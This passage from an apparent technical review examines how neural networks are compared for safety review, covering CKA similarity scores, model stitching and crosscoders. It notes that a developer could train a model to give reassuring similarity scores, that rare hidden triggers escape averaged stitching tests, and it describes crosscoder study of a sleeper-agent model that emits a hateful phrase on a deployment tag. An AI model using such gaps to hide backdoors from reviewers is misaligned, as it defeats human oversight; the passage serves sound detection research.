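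They confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the activations for one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA fell to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA greatly, but only when they were moved very far.

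In another experiment, they trained a network to change its own CKA map, a grid showing the CKA between every pair of its layers, while penalising any departure from the original outputs. The resulting maps closely resembled the chosen targets, which included a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent before this training. In a network trained to make all its layers look similar, they found that part of one class had moved away from the other images, much as in the theory.

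CKA can also be high between networks that have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one that had memorised random labels and with one that had random weights. The early layers scored fairly high in both comparisons, although the networks' filters looked nothing alike.

Davari and colleagues accept that most of these changes were deliberate and may seldom arise in ordinary training, and they say they do not want to discredit CKA. They mainly warn about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. A safety reviewer will often not know or control how a model was trained, and a developer with something to hide could train a model to produce a reassuring score.

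### Low scores for matching parts

Networks with the same parts can have a low CKA score even without manipulation. Suppose two networks use the same two uncorrelated neurons, equally strong. The first network has ten copies of neuron 1 and one of neuron 2, and the second has one copy of neuron 1 and ten of neuron 2. Each of the ten copies has a tenth of the single neuron's output weight, so both networks compute the same function. Every neuron has an exact counterpart in the other network, but CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20. With 100 copies instead of ten, CKA falls to 0.02, while CCA remains at 1.

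*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the general result that duplicating neurons can push linear CKA towards zero between two networks that compute the same function. Near-duplicate neurons also occur in real models such as GPT-2.

Noise that plays no part in the computation can also lower similarity scores. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical sets of activations that vary in k dimensions, and adds strong noise to one of them. The CKA between them is then at most roughly √(k/P), where P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is 0.1.

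Too few inputs cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 as the ratio of neurons to inputs grows, even for random and unrelated activations. For two layers of independent Gaussian noise with p neurons each and n inputs, the score is about p/(p + n), so 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs give 0.8. A debiased version of CKA corrects this and is the better choice for comparing wide layers on a small test set.

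### No measure wins every test

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests in *ReSi*. Two tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or predictions between models that differ only in their random seed. Three check whether it separates groups of models trained on different labels, with different misleading clues in the data, or with different amounts of image or text alteration. The last checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

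No similarity measure did best on every test. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, CKA scores did not reflect some important differences. For BERT models that classify film reviews, the scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the similarity of the models' predicted probabilities, but −0.06 with the similarity of their accuracy.

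The test with misleading clues is the closest to a safety reviewer's task. Klabunde and colleagues added tokens to the training text that indicated the right answer with varying reliability, so some models learned to rely on them more than others. On a scale where 1 means a measure separated these groups of models perfectly, CKA scored 0.38 for the BERT models and no measure scored above 0.64. In the corresponding test with ResNet18, CKA scored 1.00. All these comparisons used the last hidden layer, so they do not show how the measures perform in the middle of a network.

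### How superposition lowers the score

In the earlier example of six features in three neurons, the two networks have exactly the same features, but their CKA is 0.5. Liu and colleagues derive the general rule. With activations y = Az, as before, the similarity between inputs i and j is

yᵢᵀyⱼ = zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA.

The entry in row p and column q of the Gram matrix G is the inner product of the directions that represent features p and q, so entries off the diagonal measure how much the features interfere. If every feature had its own perpendicular direction of length 1, G would be the identity matrix and the similarities would depend only on the features. In superposition, the similarities also depend on how the network arranges the features' directions.

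Liu and colleagues assume that the features are "white", which means that they are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero and equal variance. As the number of inputs grows, RSA and linear CKA then both approach the cosine between the two networks' Gram matrices:

tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) · tr(G₂²)).

The feature values have disappeared from the formula, just as they did from the formula for one-to-one matching.

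To see how low the score can go, suppose that both networks have m neurons and the same n features, and that the entries of A₁ and A₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The numerator equals ‖A₂A₁ᵀ‖², the sum of m² squared entries. Each entry adds up n independent products and has an expected square of n, so the expected total is m²n. The expected value of tr(G²) for either network is mn(m + n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

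m / (m + n + 1).

With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the numerator is 10 million and the denominator 110.1 million, so the score is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same 1,000 features. If only ten features are active at a time, the k·ln(n/k) rule for recovering them gives about 46 neurons, so 100 may well be enough to recover all 1,000. Even with 999 neurons, the score would be only 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 features, the scores closely followed the predictions.

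Because compression lowers the score, it can also put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion. They simulated networks with 1,000 features each and varied both the share of features in common and the number of neurons in the second network. For partly shared features, the same expected values give a score of

u · √(m₁m₂ / ((m₁ + l + 1)(m₂ + l + 1))),

where l is the number of features in each network and u is the share they have in common. Take a first network with 450 neurons:

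| Neurons in second network | Features in common | Approximate CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 450 | 70% | 0.22 |

The pair with fewer shared features has the higher CKA score because its second network is less compressed. A reviewer who ranked the pairs by CKA would wrongly conclude that this pair shares more features.

### Do trained networks mix their features independently?

Independent mixing is close to a worst case. Networks with the same architecture and training data may arrange their features in similar ways, which would raise the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that real features often occur together, which violates the assumption of white features, and mention neuroscience evidence that some prominent features have dedicated neurons in many individuals.

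Kornblith and colleagues found high scores between separately trained layers, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions fails in practice. If separately trained networks mixed thousands of equally strong features independently, their layers should score low unless they had far more neurons than features. A few strong features that both networks represent similarly would produce high scores, even if the networks mixed the weaker features quite differently. The 0.09 figure therefore shows how misleading a low score can be, but it does not predict the scores of trained networks.

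Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by training the mixtures instead of drawing them at random. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress and reconstruct the same 1,024 features. The mixtures still differed, and linear regression from one network's activations to the other's became less accurate as compression increased.

The earlier results on pretrained image models are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues scored 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP using linear regression, not RSA or CKA. The results are consistent with the theory but do not test the Gram matrix formula, and they include no language models.

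Their account could also explain why larger models tend to look more alike, because a larger model can store its features with less compression. If so, higher similarity scores would not necessarily mean that larger models share more features.

### A score does not locate the difference

A more basic problem for diffing is that these measures reduce two layers to one number. If two layers have the same 1,000 uncorrelated neurons with equal standard deviations, and one neuron in the second layer is replaced with an unrelated one, CKA falls from 1 to 0.999, whichever neuron is replaced. If that neuron has only a tenth of the standard deviation of the others, as a detector for a rare trigger might, CKA falls by about one ten-millionth.

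*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar rule for small changes in general. Its upper bound on the fall in CKA is roughly proportional to the square of the change's size, so a change one-tenth as large can lower the score by only about a hundredth as much. Small changes to a layer can still matter. Davari and colleagues cite work by Frances Ding and colleagues in which removing a layer's weak principal components hardly affected CKA, even when it made the layer much less useful for classification.

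Examining how a similarity score is calculated recovers some of the detail that the score leaves out. Kornblith and colleagues took each principal component of one network and measured how much the other network's table of input similarities scaled and rotated it. This shows which patterns of variation across the inputs the two networks share. But each pattern can involve every neuron in a layer, and the analysis is least informative about weak patterns, where a rare but dangerous feature would be.

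## What model stitching can and cannot show

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations, whereas a similarity score only compares the two sets of activations. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. If it performs well, the late layers can evidently use activations from a network they were never trained with. Researchers disagree about whether this also means the two networks work alike.

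### Joining two networks

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
2. Choose a layer, and keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
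3. Insert a small new layer, the stitch, between the two halves.
4. Train only the stitch.
5. Measure the error of the combined network on test data and subtract the error of the unstitched receiver. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The stitch is usually a linear map with a constant added, s(a) = Wa + b. In image networks, it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same W at every position, so it can mix filters but cannot move information between positions. In transformers, the same map acts on each token's vector separately.

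Without a stitch, the receiver gets its inputs in the wrong order and at the wrong scale. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers and found that, without them, joined image classifiers mislabelled more than 99 per cent of images. But a stitch that is too powerful could learn the task by itself. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the whole combined network, a good result no longer distinguished a trained sender from a random one. They therefore kept the stitch simple and checked it with an untrained sender, which gave a high penalty, especially when they joined the networks at deep layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning.

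### Fitting the stitch to the task or to the activations

Researchers train stitches towards different targets. Let S(x) be the sender's activations at the cut, R(x) the receiver's activations at the same point, and h the receiver's late layers. Fitting to the task means choosing s so that h(s(S(x))) predicts the correct labels. Fitting to the activations, or direct matching, means making the average of

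‖s(S(x)) − R(x)‖²

as small as possible. A third option is to fit the stitched network's outputs to the receiver's own outputs, including its mistakes.

Testing a stitched network on the task can lead to the opposite conclusion from testing how well the stitch reproduces the receiver's activations. Suppose that the receiver has two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and its late layers use only the first. A sender that holds only the first coordinate can be stitched in with no loss of task performance, but the best fit to the activations leaves half of their variance unexplained. Now suppose that the second coordinate has a hundredth of the first one's variance but determines the output. The same sender then explains 99 per cent of the variance, but the stitched network fails at the task.

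Lenc and Vedaldi saw a milder version of this when they trained maps to undo the effect of turning images upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps fitted to the activations reproduced the activations more accurately than maps fitted to the task did, but led to more classification errors.

### The case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three sender networks into an ImageNet classifier that had an error of 43 per cent on its own. They fitted the stitches to the task.

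| Last layer taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on photographs of places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable, regardless of what the sender was trained to recognise. At the fifth layer, the sender trained only on places raised the error by 22 percentage points, so deeper layers seem more specific to the task.

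Bansal and colleagues found much closer agreement between networks trained on the same task. They stitched together pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds, at many depths and in several architectures, and the error rose by at most 3 percentage points. When they stitched ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels into a network trained with labels, the error rose by at most 5 points. They conjecture that almost all networks produced by the same training procedure can be stitched together at every layer, a property they call stitching connectivity. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) reports that Csiszárik and colleagues also showed in 2021 that independently trained networks have compatible internals.

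Stitching also avoids some of the errors of similarity measures. Random coordinates lower CKA, but a stitch can give them zero weight. In one comparison by Bansal and colleagues, CKA between two networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The penalty can also be negative. A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. The researchers interpret this to mean that the sender had learned a better version of the same features.

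These results may not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found almost no matching groups of neurons in the deep layers of similar networks. Their test required a combination of the other network's neurons to reproduce each neuron, whereas a stitch fitted to the task has to supply only the information the receiving network uses to produce its output. In a classifier with ten classes, that information may occupy only about ten dimensions, as in the networks of Kornblith and colleagues.

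### Carrying features between language models

If a linear map can translate one model's activations into another's, it should also translate directions researchers have already identified. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on pairs of different-sized language models from the same family. For each pair, they trained one map from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger one's and another map back. They fitted both maps to the activations and added a penalty when applying one after the other did not return the original vector.

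They then measured the loss in predicting the next token:

| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

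Every stitched model did worse than both of the models it came from, though Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. When Gemma 2B was stitched into 9B, the loss was 0.92 higher than the receiver's, so the probability given to the correct token was typically about 2.5 times lower. The maps carry much, but not all, of what the receiver needs.

Mapping activations from the small model's space to the large model's and back raised the loss by less than 1 per cent. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because a larger space can hold everything in a smaller one, and this test uses none of the large model's layers.

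The maps worked better for transferring probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. The researchers trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them, without retraining, to Pythia 160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

Steering vectors gave mixed results. For several European languages, Chen and colleagues calculated a vector in one Gemma model's activation space that separates the language from English. They mapped this vector into the other Gemma model and added it to that model's activations while it answered English prompts. For some languages, the mapped vector made the model reply in the target language about as often as a vector computed in that model did, but for others it had almost no effect. Vectors for more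 common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

The researchers also transferred whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, ran them through the smaller model's SAE, and mapped the result back. McCann used rotations for a similar transfer, but these maps can also stretch and compress the space. The transferred SAEs reconstructed activations better than random SAEs but much worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, leaving as much as 42 per cent of the variance unexplained in the Gemma example. In the Pythia models, training that started from transferred SAEs needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach high accuracy.

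The main limitation is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) transferred from a smaller model to a larger one can read and write only in a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It cannot show anything new that the larger model represents outside that subspace.

To compare how well different kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. They classed features that were active in every version, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. One feature that switched off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also switched another head on.

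Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models within one family, with the same tokenizer and general internet text. A reviewer comparing models from different companies would have none of these advantages.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Stitching can succeed between layers that seem unlikely to correspond. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to layers of different shapes and found unexpectedly high accuracy in small ResNets. According to *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), the successful stitches included some from late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another. A successful stitch therefore does not even show that two layers are at the same stage of processing.

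Smith and colleagues then tested networks known to use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that each digit always appeared on the same colour, and either the shape or the colour was enough to identify the digit. One network had been trained on images with random background colours, so it could rely only on shape. Another had learned to classify by colour and ignore the digit. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images with both clues, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

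The colour network's activations might still have carried some information about shape, which the stitch passed on. To rule this out, the researchers trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits in them, and stitched it into a receiver that had been trained on grey digits and scored 99 per cent on them. They trained and tested the stitch using only colour patches. The stitched network scored 100 per cent on colours at every layer.

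They also replaced the sender with random noise. For each class, they drew one random vector and added small random variations to make thousands of examples. A network trained on ImageNet classified this noise with 100 per cent accuracy when they inserted it at any of the last three points they tested. Accuracy was below 5 per cent at the first two points, but they did not tune the stitch's training, so longer training might have raised it.

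Linear algebra explains why this is possible near the output, where each image has become a single vector. Suppose that the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, with linearly independent centres c₁ to c₁₀, and that the receiver assigns the targets t₁ to t₁₀ to its ten classes. Put the centres in the columns of a matrix C and the targets in the columns of T. Then

W = T·C⁺,

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, satisfies W·cₖ = tₖ for every k. The stitch can therefore send any cluster to any class. Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked well in the later layers.

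Stitching from an untrained network does not guard against this problem. The stitch fails because an untrained network's activations are not well separated by class. This shows that the stitch cannot create the clusters, but it can still relabel clusters that a sender formed for different reasons. Accuracy fell as the researchers spread out their noise clusters, which supports this explanation.

Most of these experiments train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned, which is not normal practice. The first colour experiment follows normal practice, so it is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation. The objection probably applies less strongly to language models. A linear map from a space with d dimensions can send at most d independent vectors to arbitrary targets, and language models have many more possible next tokens than dimensions. Chen and colleagues also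 fitted their maps to activations rather than labels. But nobody has tested this argument by repeating the colour experiment with language models.

### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that ordinary stitching misses such cases because it does not test which inputs each network treats as the same. For example, a network that uses only colour has identical activations for a red image with a 0 and a plain red image, while a network that uses digits has very different activations for the two.

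Their remedy uses this difference to train the stitch. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image x′ until the sender's activations for it are almost the same as for a real image x:

‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ / ‖S(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small tolerance. They then train the stitch on the artificial images, so that it reproduces the receiver's response to x′, and test it on real images. If the receiver also treats x′ and x alike, the stitch works on both. If not, the stitch learns the wrong response and fails on real images. The method cannot use labels as the target, because x′ keeps the label of x and the stitch would learn the same thing as before.

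They tested this by stitching four networks (the senders) into one CIFAR-10 classifier (the receiver): the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and one trained on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. The last did hardly better than chance on ordinary images. Yet under ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers, whether the stitch was fitted to labels, outputs or activations, so fitting to activations is not a sufficient safeguard. With the artificial images, the pixel network's agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance.

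Agreement also fell faster for the copy trained from another seed than for the classifier stitched to itself. Ordinary stitching may therefore exaggerate how alike independently trained networks are. However, the artificial images are unlike anything the networks would normally process, so two networks could use the same information in photographs and still respond differently to these images. Consistent with this, Athanasiadis and colleagues found higher agreement between networks trained to resist small changes to images designed to fool them, and they cite earlier work in which such training reduced the peculiarities of individual networks.

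The remedy also made stitches much less likely to use clues that neither network had learned. The researchers repeated their tests with other image architectures, including vision transformers, and reached the same conclusions. But they concede that no independent standard of similarity exists for judging the method, and they did not test language models.

### Requiring good stitches in both directions

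Almudévar and Ortega propose a different safeguard, stitching each network into the other. For each direction, they divide the accuracy of the stitched network by the accuracy of its receiver, and they take the lower of the two ratios as the score. One direction is not enough because a sender can contain more information than the receiver needs. For example, a layer can always be stitched into the next layer of its own network by using the network's own computation between them as the stitch, but the reverse may be impossible if that computation loses information.

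Researchers have proved that, if there are no limits on the stitch and the receiver makes the best possible use of its activations, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the information about the label that the receiver's do. Perfect stitches in both directions therefore mean that two layers contain the same information about the label. In practice, results often differ between the two directions. The researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. Many pairs had similar ratios in both directions, but others had very different ones.

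This rule would catch some of the misleading cases. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched an ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, into a network that had to use shape because the texture in its training images had been altered. Stitching in the opposite direction reached at most 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for the receiving network alone. But the researchers suspect the shape network was just less accurate, so the failure may have little to do with texture and shape.

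The rule would not detect the difference between the colour and shape networks. Smith and colleagues also stitched the shape network into the colour network, and at some layers the result was again more accurate than the receiver. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the two networks are equivalent on those images, because colour and shape each determine the label completely. Stitching in both directions does not show which clue each network uses, which is what a safety reviewer wants to know.

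Model stitching is a stricter test when the task is more demanding. When Almudévar and Ortega reduced 100 image classes to 20 broader ones, the same pairs of layers scored higher, as their theory predicts. Their experiments covered only image classifiers, with no transformers and no stitches between different architectures.

### How a stitch can hide a difference

For diffing, even a stitch between networks that use the same information has a serious drawback, because training it can remove the difference that a reviewer is looking for. Suppose that u measures how rude a request is, v how dangerous it is, and a network's output how strongly it tends to refuse. Three networks have two coordinates each at the cut:

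| Network | Activations at the cut | Late layers compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (u, v) | first + second | u + v |
| B | (u, 0.1v) | first + second | u + 0.1v |
| C | (u, 0.1v) | first + 10 × second | u + v |

B has a real fault, since it gives danger only a tenth of the weight it has in A. C merely stores v on a smaller scale and corrects for that later. If we stitch B into A and fit the stitch to A's activations, the stitch multiplies the second coordinate by 10, and the combined network computes u + v with no penalty. Stitching C into A gives the same stitch and the same result. Stitches from A into B and from A into C both multiply the second coordinate by 0.1, again with no penalty. Stitching therefore gives identical results for the faulty network and the harmless one in both directions.

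The difference is visible only if the late layers are compared too. Training the stitching layer from A into B on correct answers would make the combined network better than B, but B's outputs already show that B refuses too little.

Rare behaviour is also hard to detect because the penalty is an average over the test data. If a hidden trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test inputs, failing on all of those inputs changes the error rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. If the stitch is trained on general text, its training data may not contain the trigger.

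Nor does a successful stitch pair single components. For the two networks whose coordinates differ by a 45-degree turn, the stitch is

W = (1/√2) · [1, −1; 1, 1],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Each coordinate of one network depends equally on both coordinates of the other, so the map translates perfectly but names no pairs. Between two residual streams with 4,096 coordinates each, W has nearly 17 million entries, and most of them may be nonzero.

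Bansal and colleagues point out that researchers can restrict the stitch to reordering neurons, but it then becomes a form of neuron matching and fails where neurons have no counterparts. In their work on transformed images, Lenc and Vedaldi tried a compromise, limiting how many inputs each output could use. Five inputs were enough for simple hand-designed image features, but the neural network needed many more.

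A dense stitch can still map directions between networks, which is how Chen and colleagues used theirs. But like Procrustes alignment, it always produces an output. Their map produced a steering vector for every language they tested, including languages where steering failed.

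## Diffing without a ready-made map of parts

To diff two networks, researchers need a common set of terms for describing both, but the terms don't have to be neurons or attention heads. Researchers can learn one set of features from both networks together. They can also describe each network through things outside it, such as test inputs, outputs or training examples. To find out what caused a difference, they can train several copies of each network and measure how much the copies differ by chance.

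### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more networks at once, with one shared list of features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Let x_A and x_B be the activations of two networks for the same token. The encoder reads both and produces a single list of feature values:

z = ReLU(E_A·x_A + E_B·x_B + c).

Each network has its own decoder, which rebuilds that network's activations from the shared list:

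x̂_A = D_A·z + c_A and x̂_B = D_B·z + c_B.

Column i of D_A, written d_i^A, is the direction of feature i in network A, and d_i^B is its direction in network B. Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ·Σ z_i·(‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖),

where the last term is an L1 penalty that keeps the list sparse.

A feature's directions in the two networks can be completely unrelated, and can even have different numbers of coordinates. They belong to one feature because it fires on the same text in both networks. So in principle, a crosscoder can still match features when neurons are reordered, coordinates are rotated or features are mixed differently. In the earlier example of six features in three neurons, feature 1 raises neuron a in one network and neuron f in the other. A crosscoder can compute z₁ = ReLU(½a + ½f), which is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise, and give this feature the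 directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It can treat the other five features the same way and match the networks exactly, whereas the best matching of neurons had a correlation of only 0.5.

To decide whether a feature is shared, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

r_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

A value near 0.5 means both networks use the feature about equally, a value near 1 means only A uses it, and a value near 0 means only B does. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that exclusive features emerge only because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. If a feature has length 1 in A, giving it a length of 0.1 in B raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would rise only from 1 to 1.005, so there would be little pressure to remove the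 weaker direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

### When a shared feature looks exclusive

Many features that crosscoders label as exclusive to one model are present in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this mislabeling to the L1 penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

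A crosscoder can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one of them, an error called "complete shrinkage". Suppose that a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations whenever it fires, and a vector of length 0.15 to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds a contribution of length s with one of length u, the loss is (s − u)² + λu. This is lowest when u = s − λ/2, or when u is zero if that value is negative. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder gives the feature a length of 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 15 per cent of the strength.

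In the other, "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two entries, one for each model. If the concept fires with strength 1 and both directions have length 1, a single shared entry has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two exclusive entries that fire on the same text also have a total penalty of 2, so training does not favor the shared entry, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, including some with identical directions.

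Their remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty that shrinks weak directions, and it discourages duplicate entries for one concept because each takes up one of the limited places. They also devised a test called Latent Scaling to check the results. For each supposedly exclusive feature, the test finds the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. The ratio of the first multiple to the second should be near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed a version of this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK may have a drawback, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries were less reproducible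 than L1 dictionaries.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a different problem: exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones and often respond to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature has twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature must account for more activity to be worth including. To fix this, they reserved some entries for shared features, gave these a lower penalty and forced each to have the same direction in both models. They then compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

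These results are encouraging, but in all of them one model had inherited the other's coordinates. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also compares models with inherited coordinates, in this case checkpoints from pretraining. The corrections and tests rely on this inheritance too. Latent Scaling looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which is meaningless if the two networks' coordinates are unrelated. Forcing a feature to have the same direction in both networks would then be meaningless as well. For independently trained networks, Latent Scaling would have to estimate a new direction in the second network, for example by regressing that network's activations on the feature's values.

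Even when one model inherits its coordinates from the other, crosscoders miss much of the difference between them. Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the crosscoder's account of the difference, and passed the result to the chat model's later layers. This closed 59 per cent of the gap between the predictions made without that addition and the chat model's own. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

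### Crosscoders on separately trained networks

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two five-layer language models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. One is an ordinary "dense" model, and the other is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But shared features will also have a cosine near zero if the models' coordinates are unrelated, so this evidence does not support their conclusion.

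They then forced some features to have the same direction in both models, which assumes that the models share a coordinate system, but separately trained models do not. The penalty settings that worked for fine-tuned models did not work here. Their best crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, but the features did not fall into three distinct groups, so these counts depend on the chosen cutoffs. They did not check what the features mean, and they trained only one model of each kind, so the imbalance in exclusive features could be due to the random seed.

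The most thorough test is Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers paired activations at the last token of each matching stretch of text. If one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the activation at "1989" is paired with the one at "9". This worked for over 99 per cent of the texts they checked.

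The "dedicated feature crosscoder" reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 entries for each model and the other 90 per cent for shared features. An entry reserved for Llama cannot read or reconstruct Qwen's activations. A test of the design used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models, and the second model's coordinates were scrambled at random. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually produced more false positives too.

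In the real models, they checked selected features by steering. Strengthening one Qwen feature made the model write propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square. A Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each of these features had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. A feature in GPT-OSS controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it removed refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find unexpected differences.

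These experiments confirm that the features affect behaviour, but the evidence that they are exclusive to one model is weaker. To measure exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separately trained stitch to translate a feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had a language model judge whether the effects were alike. A feature gets the highest exclusivity score if its effect does not carry over at all. A Llama feature for floating islands received this score after its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so a poor translation is at least as likely to explain the score as a real difference between the models. The researchers claim only that the other model lacks a matching direction, not that it lacks the concept.

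They also report that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The number of exclusive features is a setting, so two copies of the same model would also receive about 6,550 each. The crosscoder's own seed also affects which features appear. In five runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the broad Communist Party feature always appeared, the American one appeared in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in two or three. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, and finds that most of the features that reappear across seeds are single neurons. The most reproducible features may therefore be tied to the neurons of one network.

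None of these studies trained a crosscoder on two models that differ only in their seed, so nobody knows how many exclusive features to expect when the data and architecture are the same. In another preliminary experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share features, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group. Without a comparison between seeds, it is hard to know whether size caused the split.

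A crosscoder can also miss how later layers use a feature. In the stitching example, B and C differ only in their later layers, so comparing A with B would give the same result as comparing A with C, even though only B is faulty.

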